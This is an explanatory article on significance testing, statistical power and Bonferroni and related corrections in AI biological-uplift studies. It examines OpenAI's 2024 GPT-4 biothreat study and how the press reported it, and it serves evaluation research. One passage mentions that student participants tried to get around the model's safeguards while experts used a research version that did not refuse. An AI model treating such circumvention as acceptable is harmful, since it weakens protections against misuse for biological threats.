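# Multiple-comparison corrections and conservative statistical tests in AI uplift studies

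## How a study arrives at "no significant uplift"

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task when they have an AI model in addition to existing resources such as the internet. AI developers and outside researchers run these experiments on tasks related to serious harm, many of them in biology, because a model that can provide alarming information may still add little to what people can find with a search engine. They normally report whether the uplift was "statistically significant".

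A finding of "no significant uplift" depends partly on the analyst's decisions. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 helps people find information about biological threats, reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy. A footnote added that the difference would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy, because they would not then have adjusted for multiple comparisons. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without the adjustment, the same scores would have marked the chatbot as a potential aid to people who want to create such threats.

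### Two groups and a difference

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups, or arms. Participants in the control arm may use the internet, and those in the treatment arm may also use the model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders score the answers without knowing which arm they came from. The researchers then subtract the control arm's average score from the treatment arm's. Because assignment is random, the two arms should otherwise differ only by chance.

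Keeping the control arm free of AI has become harder now that search engines display AI-written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, describes studies that limit control participants to "2023 level online resources" for this reason. Control participants who get help from AI, by accident or by cheating, raise their arm's average, which makes a real uplift harder to detect.

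Most of these experiments are small. OpenAI limited its study to 100 participants because of cost, time and the wish to expose few people to hazardous information. Hands-on laboratory studies have often been smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a much larger randomized trial, mentions earlier studies with ten participants or fewer.

### From scores to a verdict

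The two averages will almost never be identical, even if the model is useless, because people differ in skill and have good and bad days. Researchers use a significance test to judge whether the difference is larger than such variation would readily produce. They start by assuming the null hypothesis, which here is that the model gives no uplift. They calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is no higher than a cut-off they fixed in advance, they reject the null hypothesis and call the uplift statistically significant. This cut-off, called the significance level or alpha, is usually 0.05.

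The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, in this case that the model gives no uplift. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the p-value therefore cannot also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the model gives no uplift. The calculation also assumes, for instance, that participants kept to the rules and that the analysts did not choose which test to report after seeing the results. If one of these assumptions fails, the p-value can be misleadingly small or large.

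Even when every assumption holds, researchers may declare uplift where there is none (a false positive) or fail to declare uplift that exists (a false negative). With alpha at 0.05, a single test of a model that provides no uplift produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. The false negative rate depends on the study's power, which is the probability of a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size, so power can only be stated for a specific effect size.

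Researchers usually measure the size of a difference between two averages with the standardized effect, d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) gives the conventional labels of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. Cohen meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer would probably notice with the naked eye.

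To see how power is calculated, suppose that graders mark answers on a 10-point scale, that individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the model truly raises the average by 1 point. The standardized effect is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Each arm has 25 people, the same number as in each arm of OpenAI's separate expert and student groups. The researchers compare the two averages with a one-sided t-test, which tests only for a difference in the model's favour, and set alpha at 0.05.

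1. If the researchers could repeat the study many times, the observed difference would vary from one repetition to the next. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is 2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points.
2. With 50 participants, the one-sided test at 0.05 requires a difference of at least 1.68 standard errors. That is 1.68 × 0.57 ≈ 0.95 points.
3. The observed differences scatter around the true value of 1 point, and the bar of 0.95 lies just below that value, by about 0.09 standard errors. A little over half of the repetitions therefore clear it. The exact calculation gives a power of about 54%.

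So if 100 teams ran this study on the same model, about 54 would report significant uplift and about 46 would report finding none. Those 46 teams would have followed the procedure correctly, but their samples happened to show a difference of less than 0.95 points.

Cohen (1990), in *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, reports a very similar figure for a design that psychology students in the 1940s learned as the proper one: 30 people per group and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. Its power to detect a medium effect is 47%, so it would miss such an effect about half the time. A fellow student of Cohen's ran a study with 20 people per group, which lowered the power to 33%, got non-significant results, and used them to attack an important branch of psychoanalytic theory.

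Power rises with the number of participants and with the size of the true effect. The same calculation, still one-sided and at alpha 0.05, gives these values:

| People per arm | Power if d = 0.2 | Power if d = 0.5 | Power if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17% | 54% | 87% |
| 50 | 26% | 80% | 99% |
| 88 | 37% | 95% | over 99% |

With 25 people per arm, researchers have a good chance of finding a large uplift but will usually miss a small one. These figures assume a single test. Correcting for several tests makes the significance threshold for each one stricter, which lowers the power further.

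### What a non-significant result leaves open

A study can find "no significant uplift" even when there is some uplift. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, made a similar point about medicine, where doctors called a trial "negative" if it showed no significant difference between treatments. They wrote that such a trial has usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference.

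If one of the 100 teams in the example observes an uplift of 0.8 points, its one-sided p-value is about 0.08, so it reports no significant uplift. But 0.8 is halfway between 0 and 1.6, so the data fit a true uplift of 1.6 points, a large effect by Cohen's labels, just as well as they fit no uplift. They fit a true uplift of 0.8 points better than either. More generally, Greenland and colleagues point out that whenever a p-value is below 1, some other hypothesis fits the data better than the null does. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) likewise gives the American Statistical Association's position that a relatively large p-value is not evidence in favour of the null hypothesis.

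A confidence interval is the range of true effects that the data do not reject at a chosen level. If the researchers' assumptions hold, 95% intervals will contain the true effect 95% of the time. For the team that observed 0.8 points, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.9 points, which includes both zero and an uplift of nearly a full standard deviation. Suppose another team tests 500 people per arm and observes an uplift of 0.1 points. That result is not significant either, but its interval runs only from about −0.15 to 0.35 points, so the data are strong evidence against an uplift of even half a point. Both results can be described as "no significant uplift", but only the larger study gives much reassurance that any uplift is small.

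Greenland and colleagues explain that power describes how often a design would produce a significant result over many repetitions if an effect of the stated size were real. The small study's 54% power therefore doesn't mean that, after a non-significant result, there is a 46% chance of a real uplift. Power is useful for planning a study or judging whether its design was adequate, but the confidence interval shows which effects the finished study leaves open.

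Medical researchers have sometimes mistaken a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding whose researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference the researchers considered worthwhile was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only five of 24 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, and similar drugs found a significant effect. Taken together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but the non-significant results had long delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

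Training in statistics does not reliably prevent people from reading a non-significant result as "no effect". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In research on Australian university students, 39% made this error when they saw the result as a significance test, against 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval. How a laboratory presents an uplift result can therefore change what readers believe about the model, even if every number is correct.

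### Why the default guards against false alarms

The mathematics doesn't require researchers to hold false alarms to 5% while tolerating misses at 46%. In their founding 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to a court convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that which error is more serious depends on matters such as the severity of the punishment and the danger that released criminals pose. Theory can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

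Most researchers now follow convention in balancing false alarms against misses. They set alpha at 0.05 and, if they plan for power at all, aim for 80%. Cohen, who proposed the 80% figure for general use, noted that it makes the risk of a miss four times the risk of a false alarm, 0.20 against 0.05. He didn't set it higher because that would often require more participants than researchers can afford. Researchers can also fix the false-alarm rate without knowing anything about the true effect, whereas the miss rate depends on an effect size they have to guess.

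The convention also has a good defence, which is that a strict limit on false positives puts the burden of proof on the person who claims a discovery. In most science, researchers gain by rejecting the null hypothesis. Someone who tries enough analyses will find a "significant" result by luck, and others may then waste years building on it. Altman and Bland accept this burden of proof for new treatments, which doctors should usually not adopt without positive evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends an even stricter limit, an alpha of 0.005, for novel claims about AI's impact, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. It also asks researchers to report effect sizes and confidence intervals.

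In a study of dangerous uplift, the null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift, and a developer that hopes to release the model has no incentive to reject it. Conservative tests therefore lose one of their usual justifications, which is that they restrain researchers who want a positive result. The burden of proof falls on whoever suspects a danger. Weaknesses in the study also tend to favour the developer, because too few participants, erratic grading and a control arm with access to AI all make a non-significant result more likely when the uplift is real.

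Psychologists have also mistaken non-significant results for evidence of no effect. Cohen describes Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's survey of 54 journal articles from 1984. In seven of the studies, the researchers had set out to support the null hypothesis and treated a non-significant result as confirmation. Those seven studies had a median power of 25% to detect a medium effect, so they would probably have produced a non-significant result even if such an effect existed.

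Altman and Bland questioned whether an absence of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. OpenAI acknowledged that misses may do much more harm than false alarms in evaluations of model risk, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want uplift researchers to reverse the usual priorities and guard more strictly against misses. Even treating the two errors as equally bad would require much larger studies. Researchers using the one-sided test would need 88 people in each arm, instead of 25, to hold both error rates to 5% for a medium effect, and about 540 for a small one.

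## The OpenAI study of GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI published its study on 31 January 2024 as an early trial of a "tripwire", a test meant to warn the company when a model might widen access to dangerous biological information. The researchers measured whether people answered written research questions better with GPT-4 and the internet than with the internet alone, and did not ask them to make anything.

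### The design

Of the 100 participants, 50 were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. OpenAI randomly split each cohort into a control arm and a treatment arm, which made four groups of 25. Everyone attempted the same five tasks in random order. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, one for each of five stages in creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

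The researchers used five outcome measures. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, completeness whether it included the details needed to carry them out, and innovation whether the participant found a novel approach. An expert from Gryphon scored these three from 1 to 10 without knowing which arm an answer came from. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader also checked them. The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's rating of the task's difficulty.

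On the accuracy score, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh pointed out that someone who made a mistake at the start but found everything else would score about the same as someone who found nothing. This rule probably makes scores more variable, because a participant can lose many points for one mistake, and more variable scores make a difference between the arms harder to detect.

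The two cohorts also used different models. Experts in the treatment arm had a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while students had the standard version. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. An automated text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations with the model and about 1% of the experts'. If the experts gained more from GPT-4, the reason may be the less restricted model rather than their training. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, partly because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

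Participants in the treatment arms could ignore the model, and a few did. OpenAI kept them in the analysis because real attackers might also wrongly dismiss the tool. Keeping them preserves the random assignment, but it lowers the measured uplift if they would have benefited from GPT-4.

### The gains

Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average for both accuracy and completeness. OpenAI reported these gains over the internet-only arms, in points on the 10-point scales:

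| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts. On magnification and formulation, students with the model did about as well as experts without it. The completeness gains are harder to interpret because language models produce long answers, while people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find. OpenAI could not tell whether the model users knew more or had only written more down.

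The other three measures showed no clear benefit. Innovation scores were low in every group, tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without the model, and participants in both arms found them about equally difficult.

### The tests

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test on every measure, for every task, in each cohort. It then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, and found no significant differences. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the procedure with the Mann-Whitney U-test, which compares the ranking of scores instead of their averages. This makes it less likely that a few extreme scores were hiding an effect, but it doesn't check the correction, because they applied the same correction both times.

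The report does not give the number of tests or the corrected significance level, so both figures here are inferred. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. If the researchers started from the usual 0.05, the corrected level was 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. If they also tested each cohort's total score on every measure, there were 60 tests and the level was about 0.0008. If they corrected for each cohort separately, each correction covered 25 tests and the level was 0.002.

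With 25 people per arm, an observed difference has to be at least 0.92 standard deviations to be significant at the 0.001 level, compared with 0.47 for a single test at 0.05. An observed difference of 0.8, which is large by Cohen's labels, would not be significant. Of the 50 inferred tests, 30 concerned innovation, time and difficulty. Including them made the threshold for accuracy two and a half times as strict as it would have been with accuracy and completeness alone.

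To assess whether the accuracy gains mattered in practice, OpenAI also counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 on each task. The researchers treated 8 as a threshold for increased concern, although only a 10 indicated a fully successful answer. They tested the differences between groups with Barnard's exact test, which is designed for comparing two proportions in small samples. More people reached the threshold with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was significant.

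The counts were so small that only a large difference could have been statistically significant. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who criticized the study's use of the correction, notes that four of 25 experts reached the threshold on the formulation task with the model and one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test, a better-known relative of Barnard's, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17 for these counts. Even without a correction, six of the model users would have had to reach the threshold to bring the p-value below 0.05.

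An appendix adds an analysis with more statistical power, in which the researchers counted how many of the five tasks each participant completed at or above a given score. Too few participants scored 9 or 10 for those cut-offs to be useful, except on ideation. With cut-offs of 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 met the cut-off on more tasks than experts without it. These differences were not significant either, though OpenAI described the effect sizes as "moderately large".

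### What the footnote means

In the main text, OpenAI reports the accuracy gains for both cohorts and then says that "these differences" are not statistically significant. The footnote to that sentence, about unadjusted total accuracy, refers only to "this difference", and OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means the difference for the experts, the students or all 100 participants.

Some arithmetic narrows this down. The text of the report doesn't give the standard deviation of participants' total scores, but it is possible to work out how small it would have to be for each gain to be significant. Assuming a one-sided t-test at 0.05, and expressing total accuracy as an average over the five tasks, the limits are:

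| Who the footnote refers to | People per arm | Average gain | Significant if the standard deviation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 | 0.88 | about 1.9 points |
| Students | 25 | 0.25 | about 0.5 points |
| Everyone | 50 | about 0.57 | about 1.7 points |

The students alone are an unlikely candidate. With a standard deviation of half a point, about two-thirds of them would have averages within half a point of their arm's mean, on a scale from 1 to 10 and under a scoring rule that heavily penalized early mistakes. The limits for the experts and for the whole sample are much more plausible, since an average over five tasks varies less than a score on one.

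Choosing between the experts and the whole sample is harder. The footnote's reasoning fits a single test on everyone slightly better, because testing the total separately in each cohort would still have meant two tests, and a strict analyst would have adjusted for both. The blog post *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quotes The Verge, which took the test to cover everyone and reported that GPT-4 gave all participants a significant advantage in total accuracy. But pooling the cohorts would mix two versions of the model, and the average would not describe either version.

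If the footnote refers to the experts, their observed gain was at least 0.47 standard deviations, roughly a medium effect by Cohen's labels. If it refers to all participants, the observed gain was at least 0.33 standard deviations, between small and medium.

### How OpenAI interpreted its results

OpenAI wrote in its summary of the study that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. The researchers went further in the discussion section. Although none of the results was significant, they took them to indicate that the research-only model may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats. They contrasted this with the conclusion of a study by the research organization RAND that language models gave no such help.

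OpenAI acknowledged that the sample allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes", and said it would use the data to calculate how many participants later studies needed. A study with such low power can't easily support the words "at most", which imply an upper limit on the uplift. If the experts' standard deviation was 1.9 points, the highest value at which their gain would pass an uncorrected test, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. A smaller standard deviation would narrow the interval, but the data would still be compatible with a gain well above the observed 0.88.

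The word "mild" is also a problem, because nobody had established what would count as a mild or a serious uplift on these scales. OpenAI also acknowledged that turning its scores into a calibrated threshold for risk had proved difficult, and that it was not yet clear how much additional access to information would be dangerous. It had used its own judgement in choosing a score of 8 as a mark of concern. Walsh objected to the rest of the sentence as well, because "biological threat creation" suggests more than finding information, which is what the experiment tested.

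OpenAI also questioned its own statistical method. It noted that many modern methods aim to minimize false positives and prevent p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. It worried more about false negatives, because a tripwire that fails to go off is unreliable. It called for statistical methods that capture the risks more accurately, but it did not propose one and still based its main finding on the corrected tests.

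In a follow-up for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested experts and novices on the same five stages but randomly assigned them to the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o, so this time novices also used a model that would not refuse. It reported the results as pass rates. OpenAI's models have advanced a great deal since then. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the company's decision to classify a later system, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High capability" in biology, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's current flagship "highly capable" across its biological benchmarks. The 2024 result is therefore still of interest for its method, but it does not show what current models can do.

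### How the press reported it

Journalists mostly repeated the phrase "at most" and left out the reasons for doubt. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* quoted OpenAI's remark that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive, but did not mention the significance tests or the footnote. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) omitted all three. OpenAI's own publicity had encouraged the short version. Its post on X, which Silicon Republic (2024) reproduced, described "current models" as "at most, mildly useful" for this kind of misuse, although the study had tested only GPT-4.

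Several outlets treated the lack of significance as proof that the model was safe. Quartz opened by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, and only later quoted OpenAI's view that the model might help experts. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, correctly reported the gains and that they were not statistically significant, but concluded that the model gave people no more information than they could find by searching the web. It welcomed this as an antidote to "unfounded fears". Altman and Bland had described the same mistake in medicine almost 30 years earlier.

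Other reports got the numbers or their meaning wrong:

- Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) wrote of "only a slight chance" that the model could help. OpenAI had measured the size of an improvement, and its study gives no probability that the model would help anyone.
- Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* converted the experts' 0.88 points into an "8.8% increase" in accuracy. That is 8.8% of the maximum score. If the experts without GPT-4 averaged 5 points, for example, the increase would be about 18%.
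- VentureBeat reported no significant improvement except a slight gain in accuracy among students. The experts' gain was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had found neither significant. The article also presented the study as consistent with RAND's, although OpenAI had stressed that their conclusions differed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* was more careful. It gave the gains for each cohort, explained that only the experts had the research version, and called the results "preliminary at best" because the model had no access to tools such as web browsing. But it too left out the footnote, so its readers couldn't know that the conclusion depended on the correction.

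*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, also gives the short version of the result, "no statistically significant uplift".

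## What correcting for many tests does to the chance of finding an effect

Researchers who test many outcomes have many chances to find something by luck. Suppose they run 50 tests, the number OpenAI seems to have run, on a model that gives no uplift, using a significance level of 0.05 for each. Each test has a 95% chance of finding nothing. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the chance that all 50 find nothing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The researchers therefore have about a 92% chance of declaring uplift on at least one outcome, and will declare it on 2.5 outcomes on average.

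Statisticians call a set of tests like this a family, and the probability of at least one false positive in it the family-wise error rate. The rate climbs quickly even in small families. In its guidance to drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration calculates that if a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on one outcome, it has a 22% chance of appearing beneficial on at least one of ten independent outcomes. A company that could claim success on any of the ten would often win approval for useless drugs. Whether uplift researchers need the same protection is a separate question, but that protection always increases the chance of missing a real effect.

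### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction follows from the union inequality, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If there is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and a 30% chance on Sunday, the chance of rain on at least one of the two days is at most 60%. It is exactly 60% only if it never rains on both days, and the more likely rain on both days is, the further the chance falls below 60%.

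For a family of m tests, the events are false positives. The Bonferroni correction sets the significance level of each test at alpha divided by m, so

P(at least one false positive) ≤ α/m + α/m + … + α/m = m × α/m = α.

If the model gives uplift on some outcomes, those outcomes cannot produce false positives, so the sum has fewer terms and the bound still holds.

Nothing in this derivation depends on how the tests are related. That makes the correction safe in any study, but it also makes it too strict when outcomes are positively correlated, because false positives then tend to occur together, like the two wet days. The following figures are for 50 one-sided tests at the corrected level of 0.001, with the same correlation between every pair of outcomes and no real effects:

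| Correlation between outcomes | Actual family-wise error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | about 2.8% |
| 0.8 | about 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

If the 50 tests are uncorrelated, the correction is barely stricter than it needs to be. As the correlation approaches 1, the tests become the same test, and the correction makes it 50 times as strict as the researchers intended.

Uplift studies should fall somewhere between these extremes. The same person usually attempts every task, and a skilled or diligent participant tends to do well on most of them. *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Tamhane and Dmitrienko, 2010) reports that correlations between outcomes in clinical trials rarely exceed 0.6. At a correlation of 0.5, the researchers could have tested each outcome at about 0.002 instead of 0.001 and still held the family-wise rate to 5%. With 25 people per arm, that would raise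 the power to detect a medium effect on any one outcome only from 8% to 12%. Most of the lost power therefore comes from correcting for 50 tests, and only a little from ignoring the correlation.

### The price in power

The table shows what Bonferroni costs in one-sided tests for families of different sizes. The required differences and the power figures assume 25 people per arm, as in OpenAI's study:

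| Tests in the family | Level for each test | Observed difference needed (standard deviations) | Power if d = 0.5 | Power if d = 0.8 | People per arm for 80% power if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 54% | 87% | 51 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 27% | 66% | 82 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.76 | 19% | 56% | 96 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 8% | 34% | 127 |

With a correction for 50 tests, only about eight of the 100 teams in the earlier example would detect the medium effect, instead of 54. Two in three teams would miss even a large effect of 0.8. If the model helps on many outcomes, researchers are more likely to detect at least one real gain, but they will still miss most of them.

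The first few extra tests cause much of the loss in power. Going from one test to five halves the power to detect a medium effect. Each test after that reduces power by less, because the threshold in standard errors rises slowly as alpha shrinks. For the same reason, a study with 50 times as many tests needs only about two and a half times as many people to keep the same power. Uplift researchers often can't recruit that many more people, for the same reasons that kept OpenAI's study to 100.

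A strict threshold also inflates the effects reported as significant. If the true effect is 0.5 and only observed differences of 0.92 or more count as significant, every significant result overstates the true effect by at least 84%.

Researchers don't have to divide alpha equally. The FDA allows companies to give more important outcomes a larger share, as long as they fix the shares before the trial and the shares add up to the total alpha. An uplift team with 50 outcomes could test total accuracy at 0.04 and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other 49. Its power to detect a medium effect on total accuracy would be about 50%, slightly below the 54% it would have if that were the only test. The team would test each of the other 49 outcomes at about 0.0002 and would detect only very large effects on them.

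### Less costly corrections

Several procedures recover some of the lost power without any extra participants. Suppose a study has five outcomes, A to E, with one-sided p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.200. Without a correction, A, B, C and D would be significant at 0.05. The thresholds under each procedure are:

| Outcome | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | Resampling, if correlations are 0.5 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
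|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Declared significant | | A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

Under **Holm's method**, the researcher first compares the smallest p-value, A's, with 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, as under Bonferroni, and A passes. Four outcomes are left, so B's p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, and B passes too. C's p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0167. C fails, so the researcher stops and declares no other outcomes significant.

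Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proved that the family-wise error rate stays at or below alpha even though the threshold is relaxed after each success. Suppose the model has no effect on three of the five outcomes. By the union inequality, the chance that any of those three has a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 3 or less is at most 5%. Otherwise, all three p-values are above that level. At most two outcomes, the two with real effects, can pass before the researcher reaches one of the three. The threshold at that point is no more than 0.05 ÷ 3, so the outcome fails and the procedure ends without a false positive. The same argument works for any number of null outcomes and, like Bonferroni's, for any correlation between them.

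Since Holm's thresholds are never stricter than Bonferroni's, a researcher who only wants to know which outcomes are significant has no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. Holm thought the new procedure should replace Bonferroni for this purpose. How much it helps depends on the data. In an example with ten outcomes, four had no effect, four had very large effects and two had moderate ones. Bonferroni detected both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure did so 57% of the time. But Holm's procedure stops immediately if the smallest p-value doesn't pass the Bonferroni threshold. None of the results in OpenAI's study passed that threshold, so switching to Holm's procedure could not have changed the verdict.

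**Hochberg.** *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Hochberg, 1988) keeps Holm's thresholds but applies them in the opposite order. The researcher starts with the largest p-value, works down until one passes, and declares that outcome and all those with smaller p-values significant. E fails against 0.05, D against 0.025 and C against 0.0167. B passes, so A and B are significant, the same result as Holm's. The two procedures would differ if D's p-value were 0.024 instead of 0.030. D would then pass, and Hochberg's procedure would declare A, B, C and D significant, even though C's p-value is above its own threshold. Holm's would still stop at C.

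This extra power depends on an assumption about how the outcomes are related. The FDA notes that Hochberg's procedure usually controls the family-wise rate when outcomes are positively correlated but can fail when some are negatively correlated. An uplift study could easily include negatively correlated outcomes. For example, participants who work faster may be less accurate.

**Resampling.** The corrections above use only the list of p-values. Resampling also uses the correlations between outcomes, which it takes from the study's own data. One version works as follows:

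1. Shuffle the participants at random into two new groups of the original sizes, keeping each person's five scores together.
2. Run all five tests on the shuffled groups and record the smallest p-value. The groups are random, so any apparent effect is luck.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The recorded values show how small the smallest p-value tends to get by chance, given how the outcomes are correlated.
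4. Use as the threshold for A the level that the smallest p-value reaches in only 5% of the shuffles.
5. If A passes, remove it and find the threshold for B from the remaining four outcomes, and so on until one fails.

If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the thresholds would be roughly those in the table. C would now pass and D would narrowly fail. The gain grows with the correlation. But the FDA warns that the method usually needs large samples, because its assumptions are hard to check in small ones. It also warns that false positives may rise if scores are distributed differently in the two arms. This is a concern with 25 people per arm, particularly if a model helps some participants a lot and others hardly at all.

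The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, proposed in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), controls the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers declare significant. This share is called the false discovery rate. When no effect is real, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects are real, it is lower, so researchers who control it instead can use looser thresholds.

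With five outcomes, the thresholds from smallest to largest p-value are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The researcher again starts with the largest p-value. E fails because its p-value is above 0.05. D passes because its p-value of 0.03 is below 0.04, and every outcome with a smaller p-value passes with it. The researcher therefore declares A, B, C and D significant, the same four as with no correction. The guarantee is weaker than a family-wise one. Over many studies, on average no more than 5% of the results declared significant will be false, but the chance that a given study contains at least one false result may be well above 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

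Benjamini-Hochberg's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of outcomes. If ten of 50 outcomes had p-values of 0.01 or less, all ten would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but only those at or below 0.001 would be significant under Bonferroni. Tamhane and Dmitrienko consider the false discovery rate generally unsuitable for the outcomes of a clinical trial. They argue that it is meant for large numbers of hypotheses and exploratory work, whereas a trial normally has a few outcomes and has to support a drug's approval. That description of a trial fits an uplift study with three tests better than one with 50.

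### Using many outcomes without dividing alpha

Researchers can avoid most of the loss of power by deciding in advance how they will draw a conclusion from the outcomes. The simplest way is to name a single primary outcome, the one measure that will settle the study's main question. They test it at the full 0.05 level, so they keep the power of a single test however many other things they measure. The FDA treats a trial with one primary outcome as having no multiple-testing problem on its main question. Exploratory outcomes need no correction either, because nobody bases a firm conclusion on them. However, if the team names accuracy as the primary outcome and the model improves completeness instead, the main test won't detect the improvement.

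Researchers can test several important outcomes in a fixed order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first that isn't significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. A false positive can't occur until testing reaches an outcome on which the model has no effect. The first such outcome has at most a 5% chance of being significant, and if it isn't, testing stops before another false positive can occur.

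The drawback of testing outcomes in a fixed order is that once one fails, no later outcome can count as significant. In the FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001, so the second does not count, although it would have been significant under a Bonferroni correction. Tamhane and Dmitrienko simulated a trial with three uncorrelated outcomes, each with 80% power if tested alone. In a fixed order, the power was 80% for the first outcome, 63% for the second and 51% for the third. When they made the first effect smaller, the power fell to 55%, 44% and 35%.

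They also simulated a compromise, the fallback procedure, which reserves part of alpha for each outcome and passes a share on to the next whenever a test is significant. Half of alpha went to the first outcome and a quarter to each of the other two. With the weaker first effect, power was 43%, 68% and 71% for the three outcomes in order. The procedure lowered power somewhat on the first outcome but roughly doubled it on the third, which is worthwhile for an uplift team that can't predict where a model will help most.

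A study can also require a significant result on every outcome. It then needs no correction, because one lucky result is not enough, but the standard is very strict. If a study has 80% power on each of two independent outcomes, its chance of success on both is 64%. With 54% power on each of five independent outcomes, the chance of success on all five is less than 5%. A developer that counted a model as dangerous only if it gave significant uplift at every stage of a process would almost never reach that conclusion with groups of 25.

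Researchers can also combine the outcomes into a composite score, such as a participant's average over several tasks, and test that once. The total accuracy in OpenAI's footnote is one such composite. Combining outcomes can raise power, which *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations* (Ristl, 2019) considers especially relevant to small trials.

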